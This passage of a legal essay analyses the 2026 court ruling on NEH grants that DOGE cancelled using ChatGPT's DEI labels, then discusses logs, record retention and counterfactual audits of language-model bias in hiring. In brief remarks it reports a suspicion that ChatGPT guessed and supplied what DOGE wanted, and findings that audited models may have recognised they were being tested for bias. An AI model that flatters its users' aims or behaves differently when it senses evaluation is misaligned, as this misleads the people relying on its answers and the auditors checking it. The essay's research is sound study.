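The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for historical research, museum exhibitions, translations and similar work. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million in all. The staff who chose the grants had asked ChatGPT about many of them and copied its answers into the spreadsheets they worked from.

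Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, holding that the grant cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Motive usually has to go to trial because people disagree about it. Here the emails, spreadsheets, prompts and sworn testimony all supported the same conclusion, and she decided the case on the documents without a trial.

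### How the grants got their label

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any.

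On March 12 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body Trump had set up to cut spending, and neither had any experience with grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he called "Detection Codes", which included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Citizenship" and "Gay". He sorted the grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The "Craziest Grants" included one for a book about HIV/AIDS movements in American prisons.

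Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable because, he testified, he wanted to find more grants to terminate. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by the term. He also testified that he did nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

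Asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined idea will produce many yeses. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, for a whaling museum's new pavilion described as offering an "inclusive" experience, and for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome.

Fox pasted the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", beside another headed "Yes / No DEI?". The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's earlier ratings. McMahon found that the government ended 1,057 grants solely because they carried the DEI label. Her opinion does not separate the grants ChatGPT labelled from those NEH staff had already rated.

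The letters to grant holders carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but he did not type the signature himself, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was a suitable way to pick grants to cancel. On April 1 he had asked DOGE to spare the projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

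One version of the letter did not mention DEI. It said, among other things, that grant holders had materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants, although DOGE had made no such finding about anyone. A grant holder who had only the letter would have been misled about who made the decision and why. The 27 documents that the government first produced in court did not mention ChatGPT either. The prompts and spreadsheets came out after McMahon ordered a fuller search and allowed the plaintiffs to question witnesses.

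### Whose answers they were

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument." DOGE had written the prompt, decided what to look for, and adopted the answers as its reasons for ending grants. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

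This closely resembles *Price Waterhouse*, where the firm relied on partners' stereotyped comments that nobody had disclaimed. Fox likewise relied on a program's comments without disclaiming them. But the partners had views of their own, while ChatGPT was answering a question Fox had written for the purpose. The "DEI Rationale" column is also about as close as a court will probably get to Justice Brennan's truthful-answer test, because it records a reason for each grant at the time of the decision.

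McDonald's ignorance of ChatGPT might have helped the government if he had made the decisions, because the plaintiffs would have needed something like the cat's paw theory to connect an unaware official with the people who gave him the lists. McMahon avoided that problem by finding that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions and that McDonald had only lent his name. She relied on the rejected request, McDonald's "it's your decision" email, and his inability to explain why some grants had survived.

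The motive mattered because, in the judge's view, NEH grants pay for private scholars to say what they think, and the government could not take that money back out of dislike for their ideas. The First Amendment allows a government to have opinions and to pay people to spread them. But NEH grant holders keep the copyright in their work, and the agency's terms require a notice that the work does not necessarily represent its views. Congress also told the agency to support work on minority and tribal communities.

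Many of the labelled grants had nothing to do with those ideas. ChatGPT had linked DEI to the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon held that these mistakes made no difference to whether DOGE had suppressed a viewpoint, because it ended the grants for what it thought they expressed. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a police officer was demoted from detective after colleagues saw him holding a candidate's yard sign. He was collecting it for his mother and did not support any candidate. The Supreme Court let him sue because the city had acted for a forbidden reason, even though it had its facts wrong.

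That rule helps anyone who challenges a decision made with a language model. The plaintiff must show that somebody acted on the model's label for a forbidden reason, but she doesn't have to show that the label was accurate or even made sense.

### Whether the grants would have ended anyway

Under *Mt. Healthy*, a government that punished someone partly for protected speech can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. McMahon did not apply that test. According to her, the government never claimed that it had ended the 1,057 grants for any reason except their perceived link to DEI, and in one brief its lawyers said they did not dispute that reason.

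The government came closest to a same-decision defence when it opposed a class action, arguing that the court would have to examine each grant separately because other grounds might have justified some of the terminations. The judge answered that the question was whether DOGE had acted on forbidden grounds, which was the same for everyone. That settles why the grants ended, but *Mt. Healthy* would in principle have let the government defend individual terminations by proving that it would have made them anyway.

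Lawyers defending the cancellations said they served legitimate goals such as merit and waste reduction. The judge found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects. The *Price Waterhouse* plurality would have rejected the argument on the same ground, because under its test a lawful reason must have influenced the decision when it was made.

The figures in the opinion suggest a better argument for the government. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It had labelled 1,057 of the listed grants as DEI, which leaves about 420 listed without that label. So DOGE listed about nine in ten of the roughly 460 grants without the label. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so the label was enough to end a grant. But it was probably not necessary for most grants, just as either of two separate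 reasons was enough to make applicant C's score too low.

The second reason was that the Biden administration had awarded the grants. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate" as far as possible, and Cavanaugh's first list was titled "Biden Grants". McMahon held that this reason was also forbidden, because it penalised people for a perceived political association. The government cannot defend a decision made for one forbidden reason by showing that it would have made the same decision for another, so on her view it had no same-decision defence left.

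This second holding looks easier to attack than the first. A scholar who wins a grant after peer review has not joined or endorsed the administration in office, and new governments often want to reconsider their predecessors' spending. If an appeals court held that a clean slate was a lawful aim, the government could argue that it would have cancelled nearly all the grants whatever ChatGPT answered. It might be too late to make that argument. Even if it succeeded, it would not be enough to save the cancellations, because the judge also found that Congress had given DOGE no power to end NEH grants, and that finding does not depend on motive.

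### Equal protection without a motive

McMahon could decide the equal protection claim without finding out why DOGE disfavored particular groups. Helen Feeney and the plaintiffs in *Arlington Heights* needed proof of purpose because they were challenging rules or decisions that were neutral on their face. When a government sorts expressly by race, its motives do not affect the test. It must show that the sorting was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it almost never can. The test for sorting by sex is slightly easier to meet.

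The judge found express sorting in Fox's list of search terms and in ChatGPT's rationales. According to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the legal advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, there were no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". In the rationales, she found hundreds of instances in which ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. It classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him, saying the film was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

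She also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes to a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and no to a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read books about war. She concluded that the difference was race. The pair is a good illustration but a weak experiment, because the projects also differed in activities, location and the wording of their descriptions.

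A model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. This was not a serious gap for the plaintiffs, who did not need to prove how ChatGPT worked because Fox had adopted its explanations and defended several of them under oath. The judge suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what DOGE wanted and supplied it, although nobody appears to have tested this.

This part of the ruling is weakest on who was treated unequally. The right to equal protection belongs to people, but DOGE sorted projects by subject. A white historian and a Black historian who each proposed a book on the Colfax Massacre would have received the same label. McMahon considered it enough that race was used as a criterion for taking away a benefit, and did not rely on the race of the grant holders. An appeals court could agree with her about the First Amendment and still find that DOGE discriminated against a topic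 rather than against people.

She also stated that when the government adopts a program's classifications in its official actions, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. This principle could apply well beyond grants. It could be read narrowly to cover only officials who, like Fox, read the explanations and endorsed them, or broadly to cover any official who uses the output. The broad reading would bring American constitutional law close to the view that only the cause matters, and it would be hard to reconcile with *Feeney* where the output does not mention the trait.

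Private employers are not bound by the Constitution, but Title VII treats an express classification much the same way, as in the case against the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power for charging women more for their pensions. Suppose the warehouse company's software had returned a sentence with the score, such as "41: likely to retire soon", and the recruiter had filed it and sent the rejection. The applicant would have an age-based reason in the company's own records, even if nobody had typed anything about age. A score of 41 alone would not give her that evidence. A company that wanted to protect itself could ask its vendor for scores without explanations, but applicants and the company's own managers would then know less about the reasons for the scores.

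### The appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the grants again for the same reasons, but she did not order it to pay anyone. The agency had begun restoring grants by June 30, according to the entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The case is now on appeal before the Second Circuit, which, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, is considering the equal protection question. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

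Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note for recipients of federal money, suggests that the ruling could serve as a framework for challenges to other agencies that used similar technology. It may, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another, and judges disagree about whether ending a grant over DEI is viewpoint discrimination. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), which McMahon relied on, the Ninth Circuit treated support for DEI as a viewpoint and thought the government had probably set out to suppress it. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reported that in November 2026 Seventh Circuit judges sounded doubtful that cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination. If ending a grant over DEI is lawful, a prompt about DEI is evidence of a lawful motive.

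### What a log leaves out

The NEH plaintiffs had an unusually good record. The President had publicly announced the criterion, the man who wrote the prompt explained it under oath, and the government conceded the main point. An employer accused of age discrimination will concede nothing, so the plaintiff will have to rely more on the employer's logs.

Fox's prompt does not prove much on its own. An archivist counting the agency's projects on diversity could have typed the same question, as could a lawyer checking whether the agency was following Congress's instruction to support work on minority communities. The prompt became evidence of a forbidden motive because Fox put the answers in a list of grants to cancel. Similarly, a personnel analyst who asks a model to estimate each applicant's age might be planning to exclude older people or checking whether the company already does. How she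 uses the estimates is better evidence of her motive than the prompt.

A plaintiff has a harder case when the prompt doesn't mention age. Suppose the warehouse recruiter asks a language model to rate each applicant's fitness to manage night shifts from 0 to 100, and the model gives lower scores to people who graduated in 1990. The log contains a lawful question and a number, and the recruiter can use it to show that age never came up. A few thousand such entries might show that older applicants score lower, but *Feeney* requires more than knowledge of that effect. The log could also show that somebody at the company ran a report on those scores and when, which would at least establish what that person knew.

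Logs usually record the values of settings but not whether anyone chose them. A pass mark of 70 may be a considered policy or the software's default. Fox left the meaning of "DEI" to ChatGPT, so nobody at DOGE chose the meaning it applied. Leaving something to a default is a kind of decision, but it is weak evidence of purpose unless the person knew what the default did.

A record of a change is much more useful. Suppose the warehouse company's software can use years since graduation as a factor, and the vendor supplies it with that factor turned off. If the log shows that the personnel director turned the factor on two days after a manager complained that the staff were getting old, the applicant can show who made the change, when, and the likely reason. If instead the vendor supplied the software with the factor turned on and the company never opened the settings page, the evidence points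 to the vendor. Configuration records could matter in the same way in *Mobley*, where Workday says its customers chose the settings.

A recorded score also does not prove that anyone used it. The log may show that the model returned 41 at 10:02 and that the recruiter sent the rejection at 10:05. The recruiter may have relied on the score, or may have looked only at the missing night-shift experience. McMahon asked whether Fox had ever departed from ChatGPT's answers, and found no example in which a yes did not lead to termination. She could safely infer reliance because the rationales went into the final lists and because Fox and Cavanaugh read nothing beyond the short descriptions. A recruiter who reads the whole résumé could agree with the score every time without being influenced by it, if the same gaps in experience explain both the scores and the recruiter's decisions.

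Some of the evidence may have been deleted. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald also used Signal, a messaging app, which automatically deleted some of their messages. The judge refused to penalise the government for this, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit. Deleted messages would matter more to a plaintiff with less other evidence.

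A saved prompt and answer may not show which language model produced the answer or everything the model was given. Companies replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, and the answer can also depend on earlier messages in the conversation or on instructions the user never sees. McMahon's opinion refers to ChatGPT without identifying a version. She did not need to identify one, because the case depended on what Fox asked and what he did with the answers. No one played Fox's role in the warehouse applicant's case, so to show that her graduation year lowered her score, she needs to know which model produced the 41 and what other input it received.

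### What employers have to keep

California has the clearest duty to keep these records. Since October 1, 2025, its employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after the record is made or the employment decision occurs, whichever is later. The term covers a system's inputs and outputs, and data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer, so it includes résumés, scores and, most likely, prompts. A system counts even if it only helps a person decide, so the warehouse recruiter's software would qualify.

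Federal regulations under Title VII require private employers to keep hiring and personnel records for one year. Once somebody files a charge of discrimination, the employer must keep everything relevant to it until the case is over. The regulations predate language models, and an employer could argue that a prompt typed into a chat window is not a personnel record. That argument should fail when the employer used the answer in deciding whom to hire, but the chat may be gone by the time a court rejects the argument.

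When someone challenges a federal agency's decision under administrative law, the agency has a separate duty to give the court everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. In McMahon, the court applied that rule to the keyword lists and the ChatGPT material.

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to preserve a working copy of the model. An employer could keep every résumé, prompt and score for four years and still be unable to produce the model that generated the scores, because the vendor had retired it. The applicant's lawyers could read those records, but they could not change the graduation year on a résumé and run the model again to see whether the score changed.

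## Counterfactual tests: changing one fact and running the system again

If the vendor still has the model that gave the warehouse applicant a score of 41, an expert can run a counterfactual test by changing the graduation year on her application and running the model again. This addresses the but-for question directly, which emails and logs rarely do. It works because the first run does not affect the second, whereas a recruiter would remember the first application. Researchers studying prejudice in people had to compare closely matched applicants instead.

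### From paired testers to language models

For a survey published in 1979, the US housing department sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask the same estate agents about homes. Two testers never behave identically, so later researchers used written applications instead. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in a study published in 2004, and found that résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black ones. A larger study in 2022 sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that study's gap at 1.6 percentage points within the same employer, and repeats its design with language models in place of the employers.

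A researcher can't easily send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so studies of this kind show an average difference but not why any one applicant was rejected. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta point out in *Conscientious Classification* (2019) that software removes this obstacle. When a program receives a fixed set of inputs, nothing else about the applicant can affect its answer. An auditor can therefore change the protected trait and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with a manager who interviews people in person.

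### Running the test

The expert first rebuilds the system the employer used, with the same model version, settings, instructions and pass mark, and then runs the application unchanged. If the model does not return the original score of 41, or a range of scores that includes it, any comparison will be about a different system.

Changing a trait such as race or sex takes more than replacing a name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers replaced names, titles and pronouns, assigned every applicant one of three similar Texas universities, and deleted details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers matched the intended ones more than 90%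 of the time in most cases. Without that check, a finding of no difference might only mean that the model had not detected the changed trait.

One rerun proves little if the model's answers vary. Chance could explain the earlier gap between 38 rejections in 100 runs and 30 in 100 with the trait changed. If 1,000 runs of each version produced the same rates, the expert could say with 95% confidence that the true gap was between about 4 and 12 percentage points. Turning off the randomness helps, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that it does not guarantee identical answers. Two of the services they used to access their models added randomness that they could not control.

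The expert also needs controls. An application that fails under the name Lakisha and passes under Emily may also pass under Ebony, in which case the model is reacting to one name and not to race. Another control is to plant a known bias and see whether the method finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in a set of rankings, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably detect planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10. In one side experiment, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, until they noticed that they had attached the Black and white names to different applications. On the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

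The expert should test the disputed application itself and record the score as well as the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a tool that changes the facts that reveal a protected trait to match the favoured group, scores the person again, and flags the case if the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark. Barach had earlier tried a simpler measure, the share of a score's explanation that came from protected facts. It did worse than guessing at finding the decisions that would change, because someone far below the pass mark may lose many points to bias but would fail even without it. The size of the change in score did far better, though partly because Barach defined a biased decision by the same rerun.

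Testing a sample is no substitute for this. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job adverts. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired answers, compares those two numbers:

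(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points on average. The test result was above 3.84, a level that chance alone would exceed only one time in 20. However, 443 profiles did better with the Black name.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest gap of that kind in the study, and gave different answers in 3,643 pairs. Together these figures imply that it accepted about 1,460 profiles only under the white name, more than GPT-3.5 did, despite its stronger average preference for Black names. Leftover randomness or a reaction to particular names may explain some of these reversals. Even so, an average preference for a group does not rule out that one of its members was rejected because of the trait.

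### Audits that point in opposite directions

The best-known audit, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found a heavy bias against Black men. It tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, using about 550 real résumés, according to HR Dive. The University of Washington reported that the models favoured white names 85% of the time and female names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. The models are also from an earlier generation than the chatbots that employers now ask for opinions, and of a different type.

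Audits that asked chatbots for opinions mostly found a preference for women, but their results for race varied. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidelines, or changed the job's location to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

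An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found the same for women but not for Black men. They had GPT-3.5 give a score out of 100 to each of about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.30 is equivalent to 6 résumés in 100 dropping by five points. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black men's chances of passing were 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, while white women's were 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 higher. The researchers later extended the work to five models, and reported in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five favoured women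 and most marked Black men down.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked each model to choose a candidate, then repeated the test with the names swapped. Across 30,800 requests, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as sex. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, the advantage for women almost disappeared.

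Newer models tend to show smaller gaps. In the study by Gao and colleagues, no model released from 2024 onward significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be chance findings given the number of tests. Four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, while GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable difference.

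Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons between groups, none of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, a Black name changed the shortlisting rate by 0.2 percentage points from a base of 56%, which was within the margin of error. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found little or no bias in four models tested on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using names that signal race or ethnicity and Indian surnames associated with caste.

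A defence lawyer could fairly cite these last two audits as evidence that current models treat names much more evenly than the models of 2023 did. The audits are weaker evidence about a particular employer's system, which may use an older model, a different prompt or résumés with other clues. The language-model audits described here covered race, ethnicity, caste and sex, so the warehouse applicant would need her own test for age.

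### Why the results differ

Training is the most likely reason for the change over time. After a model learns from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further to behave well, partly to remove prejudice. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) that this further training caused the preference for women and minorities, though they had no direct evidence. The changes across OpenAI's successive models fit an overcorrection that the company later reduced, but they also fit other explanations.

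The prompt can also affect the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts and found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates over white ones, while language about cultural fit put non-white candidates at a disadvantage. An auditor who uses a neutral advert could miss both effects. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that realistic detail about the employer can also bring out a bias that does not appear with a bare prompt.

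Asking a model to choose between candidates is a different test from asking it to score them. A model that must choose between two nearly equal candidates can break the tie on a name or a position in the list. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that models do not reliably abstain when candidates are equally qualified, and that many do not consistently pick the better candidate when there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran let their models declare ties, which may be part of the reason they found so little bias. But comparison does not always bring out more bias than scoring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues, and the results were further from the fair outcome when the models scored and shortlisted candidates than when they compared them directly. It is sensible for an expert to use the same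 format as the employer.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time, and most of them, when later asked the purpose of the request, described a test of fairness or bias. The models may have tied the candidates because they detected the test, or simply because the text was identical, since they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Either way, a vendor's demonstration that its model ranks identical résumés equally is almost no evidence of how the model ranks real applicants, whose résumés differ.

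Finally, the output that matters may be a written summary rather than a score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries that models wrote of 1,073 invented résumés. Changing the name on a résumé affected the summaries' evaluative language more than their factual content. If a recruiter reads such summaries, an audit of scores alone would miss these differences.

### Whether anyone can change only a person's race

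Some scholars think the method rests on a mistake about what race is. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that race does not work like a drug in a trial, which a researcher can give or withhold while everything else about the person stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use religion to explain the problem. Being Catholic largely consists of holding certain beliefs and following certain practices, rather than causing them, so nobody could remove the Catholicism and leave the rest in place. They argue that sex and race are similar, because social facts partly make up what it means to be a woman or to be Black. A diagram with an arrow from "sex" to "choice of university department" therefore treats two things that are not fully separate as cause and effect.

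Suppose an expert tests for race discrimination by changing the name on Derek Mobley's application to Workday's customers but leaving his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men. The test then compares Mobley with a white Morehouse graduate, of whom there are few. If the model marks Morehouse down, both versions lose the same points and the expert reports no effect of race. If the expert changes the college too, an employer can object that the test has altered a qualification. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before asking what would have happened to someone of another race, one has to specify what the racial categories are and what belonging to a different one would mean. An auditor answers those questions, perhaps without noticing, by choosing which lines of a résumé to edit.

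Kohler-Hausmann has a further objection, which better editing would not answer. In her view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, and a finding about causes cannot justify the condemnation without an account of what racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of what is fair. An example from Kleinberg and colleagues supports her argument, though they do not share her view. They imagine a college whose applicants' teachers write weaker letters for students of one race. A program that has each student's race as an input can learn to correct for the weak letters. A counterfactual test would show that race affected the score, just as it would for a program that penalized those students for their race.

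Defenders of testing most often reply that the test only needs to change a signal of race, not race itself. That reply is stronger for software than for people, because the model receives only the text. Whether a different name would have raised the score has a definite answer, whatever race turns out to be. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) dispute the usual next step, which equates the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. They stress that this matters because such studies could establish or discredit a claim in court.

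Others regard race as a bundle of features and would change them one at a time or in groups. For Mobley, that would mean separate runs for his name, his college and any Black professional associations he listed, and then a run that changed them all. The judge could see which features affected the outcome and decide whether the law should count them as race. A third reply, proposed in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), is to leave the person's race unchanged and find what else would have had to be different to produce another outcome. An auditor could then check whether Black applicants needed more years of experience than white ones to get a favorable result.

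American courts have mostly taken the counterfactual view for granted. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said that the central question in a job discrimination case is whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way, all else being equal. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl cites the decision in support of a causal theory of discrimination, and asks whether that theory is right. For now, a plaintiff has little to gain from telling a judge that the question in *Carson* makes no sense. The criticism is most useful when a test finds that changing the name does not change the score, because race may still have affected the score through something the expert held constant. It does little to weaken a finding that changing the name lowers the score.

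### What a test proves under each standard

To win damages under a but-for standard, an applicant must show that her own case would have come out differently. An audit like the one of GPT-3.5, which found an average gap of 2.12 points, is almost useless for this by itself, because the two names got the same answer in 94% of the pairs. Rerunning her application with one fact changed gives strong evidence if it turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the model's answers vary between runs, the reruns give her only a probability, which the formula for the individual case converts into a range.

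Title VII's motivating-factor rule is easier to satisfy. If rerunning the system under another name raises an applicant's score, that is enough to show that the trait counted against her, even if the new score is still below the pass mark, as it was for applicant B. An average effect in a sample is weaker evidence, because the model may not have treated her like the average applicant. The same evidence would help a man rejected by one of the models that favour women. Since *Ames*, he faces the same standard of proof as a woman would.

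Under the traditional view, only people have motives, so even a perfect test of the model on the disputed application does not prove intentional discrimination unless somebody knew of the bias and adopted it, or chose the tool because of it. The date of the test therefore matters, because an audit that the employer commissioned before the rejection shows what the employer knew at the time, and the expert's later test cannot. For an employer that kept the tool, a counterfactual result is also more damaging than a report of unequal average scores, because it shows that the tool responds to the trait or a signal of it.

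A disparate impact claim needs different evidence, the selection rates of real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues also calculated these for GPT-3.5. Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants if the district took only those rated 5, and lower rates if it took everyone rated at least 4, although the sample was too small to be sure of either difference. Their name test could not establish whether there was a disparate impact, since a model can treat names identically and still mark down features that are more common in one group. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the applications, the selection rates hardly changed, and software could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés for professional jobs in Australia, adds a caution for plaintiffs that being able to recover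 someone's ethnicity from a résumé does not prove that ethnicity affected the decision.

Medical leave is harder to change in a test than a name, because an expert who removes the leave has to decide what activity to put in its place. If one of the Meta workers took ten weeks off and the company's tools recorded no activity, the expert could fill the gap with the worker's own average, the team's average or the activity from the weeks just before the leave. Barach discusses the same choice for race and sex, and prefers the favoured group as the baseline because a program that ignores the trait then shows no change. For leave, the nearest equivalent is the worker's own output in ordinary weeks. If a worker's score falls only because the gap counts as zero output, all three replacements would show a clear effect.

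### The employer's use of the same test

To prove a same-decision defence, an employer can rerun the application without the forbidden reason. If the model still rejects the applicant, that result is better evidence of what would have happened than a manager's word, and it comes close to the proof that the *Price Waterhouse* plurality demanded.

The plaintiff's lawyers should check whether the employer left in other information that reveals the trait. If Workday's customers removed Mobley's name but left Morehouse, a historically Black college, a second rejection would prove only that his name was not necessary for the rejection. The lawyers should also ask how many times the employer ran the system. If the model rejects an applicant in 62 of 100 runs with the trait removed, that may satisfy the balance of probabilities, provided the trait never helps anyone. It falls well short of the clear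 and convincing proof that an employer needs in a whistleblower case.

The employer has a harder time relying on a general audit, because failing to find a bias does not show that there is none. Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring test detected no penalty against Black names in rankings, but the margin of error was too wide to exclude one. After adding 12,000 more ranked places, they found that any penalty was smaller than 0.052 places in the ranking, below the largest penalty an earlier study had reported, 0.067. In lending and triage they could exclude only much larger penalties, of 0.232 places or more in one of the two fields. An employer who must prove that bias made no difference should lose if the test is inconclusive, just as a plaintiff who must prove bias does.

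An employer might defend a decision by showing that it depended on the order of the CVs. Suppose a model compares two finalists and picks the woman, who is listed first. The man's expert swaps only the names, and the model picks him. The employer swaps only the order, and the model again picks him. His sex and his place in the list are then both but-for causes, so the employer's test does not help it, just as the missing licence did not help it against applicant D. If swapping the names alone had made no difference, the employer could argue that he would have lost anyway because he was listed second. Title VII does not forbid arbitrary decisions, but the plurality in *Price Waterhouse* spoke of a legitimate reason, and a judge may hesitate to call a candidate's place in a list legitimate, especially as no employer would admit to choosing on that basis.

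Neither side's rerun shows how a recruiter would have used the model's score. A recruiter might have rejected the warehouse applicant with a score of 75 or interviewed her with a 41.

### Models that have changed or gone

By the time a case reaches an expert, the vendor may have replaced the model. An expert who tested a 2026 OpenAI model to find out why GPT-3.5 rejected a Black applicant in 2023 would probably find no bias and draw the wrong conclusion about GPT-3.5. Testing the wrong model can also favour a plaintiff. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024 differed by nearly three points in their preference for Black names, so a company that used the larger model could be blamed for the smaller one's behaviour if an expert tested the smaller one. An and colleagues warned that their results described a model at only one point in time.

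A model is easier to test later if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can keep a copy. An employer that used such a model can store the exact file with its prompts and settings. When a company offers a model only through its own service, customers can't keep a copy, and the expert depends on the vendor to run it again.

Without the original model, an expert can at best test the most similar versions available and report how similar they are. If the versions before and after the missing one both lower the applicant's score because she graduated in 1990, it is reasonable to infer that the missing version did too. The inference is stronger if both versions also reproduce the scores in the employer's logs for other applicants. If their results differ from each other or from the logs, the test is evidence only about the versions tested,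 not the one that gave her 41.

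## What a model says about its reasons, and what its workings show

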